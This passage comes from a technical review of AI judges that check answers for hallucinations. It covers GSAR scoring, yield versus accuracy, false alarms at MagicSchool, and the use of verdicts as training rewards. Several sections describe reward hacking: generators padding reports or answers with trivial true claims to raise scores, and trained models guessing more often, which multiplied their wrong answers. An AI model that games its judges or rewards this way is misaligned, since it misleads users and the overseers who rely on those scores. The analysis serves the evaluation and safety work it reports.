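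A different design evidently doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Decider may have learned some of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes, because its training code uses that model to label artificial examples. Judges can also appear to make the same mistake when the human label is wrong. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on datasets with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. Li and colleagues rechecked 26 answers that both Jev and GPT-6 Astra had supposedly misjudged in HaluEval, a set of machine-made hallucinations. The evidence didn't support the label in 24 of them.

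Liu and colleagues report that, on source conflicts, Decider and GPT-6 Sol were both wrong on only 4% of the answers, and that these shared errors made up 13% of the errors that either made. This low overlap isn't good evidence that they make an ideal pair, because two judges that lean in opposite directions can't share many errors. GPT-6 Sol missed only about 56 hallucinated answers and Decider raised only about 55 false alarms, so they could share at most 111 errors. The published figures imply that they shared between 101 and 108, which is nearly the maximum and about three times the 33 or so expected if their errors were independent.

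GPT-6 Sol therefore repeated at least 45 of Decider's 55 false alarms, and Decider caught at most 10 of the 56 hallucinations that GPT-6 Sol missed. The two behave much like one judge with two thresholds, so a team would learn almost nothing from having GPT-6 Sol confirm a Decider flag or Decider confirm a GPT-6 Sol pass. A person's time would be best spent on the answers where the two disagree, nearly all of which GPT-6 Sol flags and Decider passes.

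A second judge does help when it can do something the first can't. Li and colleagues report that, on a test of difficult correctness questions, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 60 of the 75 that Jev got wrong. They then ran a live cascade on 570 new pairs of answers, keeping Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and passing the other 74% of pairs to GPT-6 Astra. The cascade was right 90.2% of the time, the same as GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost a quarter less. Liu and colleagues built their cascades only from decision models, so they did not test whether passing doubtful contradiction and instruction cases to GPT-6 Sol would close the gap. Li and colleagues' results suggest it might, though at much more than 1% of the cost.

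### One prompt and no explanations

All the results on source conflicts come from one dataset and one prompt. The prompt lets the judge accept whatever it can "reasonably" infer from the source. A different prompt could change both of GPT-6 Sol's error rates a great deal, as it did for GPT-4o in the FACTS Grounding tests.

Liu and colleagues also told GPT-6 Sol to return a verdict and probabilities without an explanation, which made it easier to compare with the decision models. We therefore can't tell from the study whether writing an explanation, or quoting the source first, would have removed some of the false alarms. The language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study explained every verdict and still repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, but they never judged the same items without an explanation. A direct test would run GPT-6 Sol twice on the same RAGTruth answers, once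 with Liu and colleagues' instructions and once with a form that requires an excerpt before each label, and have people read the answers on which the two verdicts differ.

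## Acting on the verdict: GSAR, a six-layer pipeline test and MagicSchool

A team can respond to a judge's verdict by sending the answer back to the generator for revision, withholding it, or passing it to a person. It can also use the verdict as a reward when training the generator. Misses and false alarms have different consequences in each case, so a judge that is good enough for one use may do harm in another.

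| Use of the verdict | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | The user gets the hallucination | An extra model call, and a rewrite that may spoil a good answer |
| Withholding | The user gets the hallucination | The user gets nothing, although a good answer existed |
| Review by a person | Nobody looks at the failure | A reviewer's time, and less attention for real failures |
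| Training | The generator earns a reward for hallucinating | The generator learns to avoid claims that were fine |

Revision can make a product worse. Out of 1,000 answers, the example judge, with its 20% miss rate and 10% false-alarm rate, sends back 40 hallucinated answers and 95 grounded ones. If rewriting repairs half of those 40, the team gains 20 good answers. That gain disappears if rewriting also spoils 20 of the 95 grounded answers, about 21%.

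That could easily happen, because the revised answer usually has to pass the same judge. If the judge wrongly flags a correct statement of the 30-day return limit, it will probably flag the same statement again, so the easiest way for the generator to pass is to drop the deadline or make it vague.

### GSAR: a score that chooses the repair

*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes an Oracle system for AI agents that investigate faults in computer systems. The system decides how much repair a report needs. When an alert arrives, several agents query logs and measurements, and another model combines their findings into a report. The judge then reads the report alongside the raw evidence and splits the report into claims.

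Each claim goes into one of four groups. Three are familiar: supported, unsupported and contradicted. The fourth, "complementary", is for a plausible alternative that doesn't conflict with the rest, such as a second possible cause of a slowdown.

The judge also records the type of evidence behind each claim, and each type has a weight: 1.00 for a match with a tool's output, 0.95 for a specific figure, 0.85 for a complementary finding, 0.70 for an observation that something is absent, and 0.60 for an inference. These weights are Kamelhar's estimates, and he recommends that each team adjust them using reports that people have graded.

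A program, not the judge, then computes the score. If *G*, *U*, *X* and *K* are the total weights of the supported, unsupported, contradicted and complementary claims, the score is

$$S = \frac{G + K}{G + U + \rho X + K}$$

where ρ is a penalty for contradictions, set to 0.5 by default. The system accepts a report that scores 0.80 or more. If the score is at least 0.65 but below 0.80, a model rewrites the report from the evidence already collected, which takes one extra call. Below 0.65, the system revises its plan and sends the agents out again, which typically costs ten to a hundred times as much as a rewrite. After two new plans it gives up and marks the report as degraded. The judge can also decline to score a report, and this triggers a new plan too.

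Kamelhar works through a report with five claims:

| Claim | Group | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Processor use on node X reached 97% at 14:02 | Supported | 1.00 |
| The request rate dropped at the same time | Supported | 0.95 |
| A runaway background job is the likely cause | Unsupported | 0.60 |
| A region-wide network event is also plausible | Complementary | 0.85 |
| The overload was brief | Contradicted | 0.60 |

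$$S = \frac{1.95 + 0.85}{1.95 + 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.85} = \frac{2.80}{3.70} \approx 0.76$$

The report therefore goes back for a rewrite. A later log shows the overload continuing until 14:17, which contradicts the last claim, so that claim adds nothing to the numerator and 0.30 to the denominator. If the rewriter deletes it, the score becomes 2.80/3.40, or 0.82, and the system accepts the report with the unsupported guess about the background job still in it.

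The formula can penalize a contradicted claim less than an unsupported one, though most readers would want the opposite. If the judge had labelled the last claim unsupported instead of contradicted, it would have added 0.60 to the denominator, and the score would have been 0.70. Kamelhar calls ρ a contradiction penalty but limits it to values between 0 and 1, so a contradicted claim can never lower the score more than an unsupported one would.

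Padding the report with one more correct reading from a tool would also raise the original score to 3.80/4.70, or 0.81, and the report would go out with both bad claims in it.

A single score is also a crude guide to which repair an answer needs. In the returns example, weighting all three claims equally gives a score of 1/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.40, so the system would start a new investigation. That might help with the free shipping claim but is unnecessary for the 60-day claim.

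### What the GSAR tests measured

For the most demanding tests, a model wrote short summaries based on FEVER, a public set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Its instructions were to include at least one confident statement that the evidence doesn't support. A strict system should therefore accept almost none of the summaries. These are the decisions on 200 of them with each of four judges:

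| Judge | Accepted | Sent for rewriting | Sent for a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 135 | 52 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 65 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 71 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 84 | 92 |

Assuming every summary contained an unsupported statement, the miss rate was 68% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Opus. On 1,000 summaries, the rates were 63% and 12%. The thresholds were the same throughout, so a team that replaces its judge has to set them again.

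Higher scores didn't mean better summaries either. Kamelhar had Opus 4.7 grade 50 of the summaries that GPT-5.4 had judged. The average grade was 1.5 out of 5, and the correlation between grade and score was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.02, so there may well be no correlation. GPT-5.4 had often counted remarks such as "the passages do not mention X" as supported. Each such remark raises the score, as the extra tool reading did, without removing the invented statement. On single claims, which leave little room for padding, the correlation was 0.53.

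The contradiction label was also unreliable. On 1,000 single claims, the judges applied it to only 31% to 37% of those that FEVER marks as refuted. They labeled many of the others unsupported, which still lowers the score. But the wrong label can affect the repair, because a rewriter that is told a claim lacks evidence will probably delete it, even when the evidence contains the correct version.

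Kamelhar also reports that the middle option, rewriting, saves a lot of computing. Without it, between 283 and 455 more summaries out of every 1,000 would have needed a new plan. Those are the summaries that scored between 0.65 and 0.80, so the saving is real only if rewriting fixes them. Kamelhar counted which action each score selected but only simulated the rewriting and replanning, so the tests provide no evidence that either one repairs a report.

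During the tests, a login to the model provider failed, and four runs silently switched to a simple rule-based judge. Kamelhar noticed only because supposedly different judges had produced identical patterns of claims. Otherwise, the runs would have looked like strong agreement between models. A live loop can fail in the same way, so a team should log which judge produced each verdict.

### Yield: how many answers are left

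*LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026), an article on InfoQ, a news site for software developers, compares six ways of making a data-extraction pipeline more reliable. Self-correction, in which a model revises its own work, and voting between outputs both failed to recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records.

Withholding still makes the remaining records more accurate, which can look like repair on a dashboard that shows only accuracy. InfoQ therefore recommends tracking yield, the share of records that pass every check. The example judge shows how accuracy can rise while yield falls. Suppose a team withholds every answer the judge flags, then adds a second and a third judge with the same error rates and independent errors.

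| Checks | Answers delivered, of 1,000 | Good answers delivered | Yield | Accuracy of delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 950 | 100% | 95.0% |
| One | 865 | 855 | 86.5% | 98.8% |
| Two | 772 | 770 | 77.2% | 99.7% |
| Three | 693 | 693 | 69.3% | 99.9% |

Accuracy climbs towards 100%, but users receive fewer good answers with every check. No number of checks can raise the third column, because

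$$\text{yield} \times \text{accuracy} = \text{share of all answers that are good and delivered}$$

and a check that only passes or withholds can't increase that share above what the generator produced, here 95%. This is why the first extraction step limited the total yield in the InfoQ test, and why the article advises fixing that step before adding checks.

Judges share many of their mistakes, so in practice a second judge would withhold fewer additional good answers than the table shows, but it would also catch fewer of the remaining hallucinations.

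In the example, withholding spares users 40 hallucinated answers but also deprives them of 95 good ones. The check is therefore worth having only if a hallucinated answer does more than 95/40, or about 2.4, times as much harm as a missing good answer. For a question about opening hours, a user who gets no answer may be just as annoyed as one who gets a wrong answer.

A team can keep more of a reply by withholding single claims instead of the whole reply. If the shop's assistant deletes "return shipping is free", the customer still learns where the refund goes. But deleting the 60-day claim leaves the reply without a return deadline, which correcting the claim would have supplied.

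InfoQ also found that deterministic checks, ordinary programs that always give the same result for the same input, did better than paid models. Its main advice is to replace generation with a lookup where possible. The shop could store its return limit as a number and have a program insert it into every reply. The limit would then be wrong only if the stored number were wrong, and no judge would have to check it.

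### MagicSchool: 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right

Passing flagged answers to a person avoids both bad rewrites and lost answers, if the person has time to read the flags. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how false alarms nearly overwhelmed the reviewers at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. The company runs 21 judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure. Most check safety, tone, teaching quality or formatting, but one checks for false facts and another for ungrounded claims. The judges run after the answer has been sent, and their flags help analysts decide what to change in the product. A separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

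Over six months the judges made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures. The company had a second model re-examine these failures, and that model didn't confirm 94% of them. The judges' results were also unstable. After a vendor upgraded the model behind the false-facts judge, the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The answers hadn't become worse, but the team needed considerable time to establish that.

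The team measured the problem by running all 21 judges on 2,482 artificial test cases, which produced about 52,000 verdicts. They then changed the judges and repeated the run.

| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision of a flag | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| False-alarm rate per verdict | 7.6% | 0.09% |

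Many judges in published tests have false-alarm rates above 7.6%, but even that rate was far too high here because real failures were so rare.

The first column is less certain than the second because the team dismissed some of the original flags by fixed rules, for example when a judge's reasoning contradicted its verdict, whereas people checked all 88 later flags by hand. The rules may have dismissed some real failures, but even if they had wrongly dismissed a hundred, the original precision would still have been only about 3%.

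### How the company reduced the false alarms

The first change was to run the same judge up to five times on an answer and flag the answer only if every run failed it. The process stops as soon as one run passes the answer, so most answers still need about one call. Answers on which the runs disagree go into a separate, lower-priority list.

This rule is very effective against random false alarms, but it can also hide real failures. If the example judge ran three times with independent errors, its false-alarm rate would fall from 10% to 0.1%, while its miss rate would rise from 20% to 49%. Repeated runs of one model are far from independent, so both changes would be smaller in practice. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the rule suitable for a review queue but not for live moderation, where a single lenient run could let a dangerous message through.

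The team also chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked best for many judgements of tone and writing, and GPT-5.4 for mathematics and structure.

The last change was to soften the instructions. Ten judges now have to pass an answer if the violation is debatable. Six flag a failure only if it dominates the answer. Eleven must consider the answer as a whole instead of flagging it for any one item on a checklist. The judge for excessive praise, for example, used to flag any answer with three phrases of praise close together, including answers that praised specific strengths in a student's work and then corrected it. Now a count of phrases is not enough, and the judge must be able to quote a clear failure that dominates the answer.

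Requiring a failure to dominate the answer would be a mistake for hallucinations, because one wrong deadline among ten correct sentences can cost a customer money. The team didn't apply that rule to the judges for false facts and ungrounded claims, though both now follow the looser rule about checklists. Together, these two judges went from about 150 flags on the test cases to one, so it's unclear whether they still catch ordinary hallucinations.

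The published results don't separate the effects of the three changes, because the team combined them differently for each judge. The team also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used for the final figures, so precision on new cases may be lower. The team left out five other judges, which check whether an answer follows long lists of instructions. These still flagged between 2% and 21% of the cases after the same treatment.

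### Checking that serious failures still get through to people

Softening the instructions too far could reduce false alarms but make a judge miss real failures. To guard against this, the team built a second set of 570 artificial cases, each with an obvious and severe failure for one of the judges to find. People reviewed every case and removed the borderline ones. Each judge in the most critical group, which includes the one for false facts, had to catch all of its cases before the team would use it.

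After the changes, all 21 judges caught every severe case, whereas the catch rate had previously varied between 73% and 100%. The judges caught more severe cases while raising fewer false alarms because the team had also tightened parts of some instructions. Correct flags on the main test cases also rose from 24 to 43, so the original judges had missed at least 19 failures despite raising 4,002 flags.

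A perfect score on only a few cases leaves the true catch rate uncertain. Each judge had between 12 and 79 severe cases. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 73.5% with 12 out of 12 caught and 95.4% with 79 out of 79.

The cases were also meant to be easy. Rohlfs and colleagues use the set to check for severe failures, not to estimate how many ordinary ones the judges miss. The difference matters for hallucinations because many have only one detail slightly wrong, as in "100 passengers and 5 crew". A team that copied this method for a groundedness judge would need a second set with subtle errors, preferably ones its own generator had made. It should also have people read a random sample of the answers the judge passed, because severe test cases only reveal failures that somebody thought of in advance.

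### Training the generator on verdicts

When a verdict serves as a reward in reinforcement learning, the judge's mistakes can affect every later answer. The generator writes many answers, a judge or another program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Random errors in the scores largely average out over thousands of answers, but the generator can learn to exploit systematic errors.

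*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a pass-or-fail reward, based on checking the whole answer against retrieved evidence. In the paper's experiments, this reward reduced factual errors in long answers more than several alternatives did, including rewards with finer gradations. On short questions, the trained models learned to decline when uncertain. They also remained informative and kept their other abilities.

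That last result is reassuring, because a pass-or-fail reward encourages the generator to write less. Suppose the judge accepts each claim independently with 95% probability. The table compares the average reward for answers of different lengths under three schemes, where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims.

| Claims in the answer | Pass or fail | *S*/*T* | *S*/(1 + *T*) |
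|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Under pass-or-fail scoring, every additional claim adds a chance of failing. The plain share of supported claims doesn't depend on length, but the generator can still raise its score by making only safe claims. The third scheme rewards length, even if the extra claims are useless.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to avoid hallucinations by putting less information into their answers, so the researchers had to adjust the reward to balance accuracy against quality. Teaching the models to refuse unanswerable questions was easier and didn't hurt their performance on other tasks.

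*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes how, if the reward also counts detail, a generator can raise its score with true statements that have little to do with the question. The returns assistant could pad its reply with facts about the refund process and never mention the deadline the customer asked about. To prevent this, the paper's reward combines the share of correct claims, the level of detail and relevance to the question.

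Adding a relevance term to the reward isn't enough if the term has little weight. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retested several training methods, including FactGRPO, whose reward is mainly *S*/(1 + *T*), with a small contribution from relevance. Supported but irrelevant filler raised the reward in the original run and again when the researchers repeated the training.

### More right answers and far more wrong ones

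The retest also included SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The generator gets no document, so a wrong answer is a factual error rather than an ungrounded claim. On 1,000 questions, FactGRPO raised the share of correct answers from 3.4% to 5.2%, which looks like a modest improvement.

The other published measure changes that impression. It is the harmonic mean *F* of two accuracies: *a*, over all questions, and *q*, over the questions that the model tried to answer. Solving for *q* gives

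$$F = \frac{2aq}{a + q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{aF}{2a - F}$$

For the untrained model, *a* = 0.034 and *F* = 0.057, so *q* is about 18%. For FactGRPO, *a* = 0.052 and *F* = 0.066, so *q* is about 9%. Dividing *a* by *q* gives the share of questions each model attempted.

| | Attempted | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 19% | 3.4% | 16% |
| FactGRPO | 58% | 5.2% | 52% |

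Training for factuality more than tripled the share of wrong answers. The results are approximate because the published figures have few digits, but a second judge's scores give almost the same numbers. The reward may explain the increase, since its main part is 0/(1 + 0) = 0 for an answer without any claims, so declining to answer is never better than guessing. A pass-or-fail reward can avoid this if it counts an honest refusal as a pass.

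Three other methods in the retest, FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL, hardly changed the number of right answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, FactGRPO and another method, FAITH, did much worse than the untrained model. These drops remained when the researchers replaced the GPT-4o judge with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. Grading with a different judge is sensible after any training of this kind, because a generator trained to score well with one judge may not score well with another, but it can't reveal errors that both judges miss.

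### Which mistakes the reward teaches

Some methods also reward the generator's reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a language model checks whether the evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning, and the reward combines the result with the correctness of the final answer. This provides more information for training than a single verdict at the end. But *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* found that directly rewarding the reasoning brought diminishing returns for the large amount of compute it required. Checking claims takes a lot of compute in any case, because training requires verdicts on a very large number of answers.

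Differences in a judge's miss rate between types of hallucination are probably a bigger danger than its average miss rate. In the PARCEL tests, models passed unsupported legal claims far more often than refuted ones. A generator trained on such verdicts would lose more reward for contradicting the source than for adding plausible details to it, so it might learn to replace contradictions with unsupported details. The judge would then report fewer hallucinations while its miss rate rose, because the remaining ones would be the kind it is worst at catching. To detect this, people would have to label answers from before and after the training and compare the judge's miss rate on the two sets.

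Kamelhar suggests also using GSAR for training, by teaching a model to prefer reports scoring above 0.80 to those scoring below 0.65. With the current formula, this would reward padding. The generator could raise a failing score by adding correct but trivial tool readings, without removing the false claim about how long the overload lasted. Requiring preferred reports to contain no contradicted claims would partly fix this, but only for contradictions that the judge recognises.
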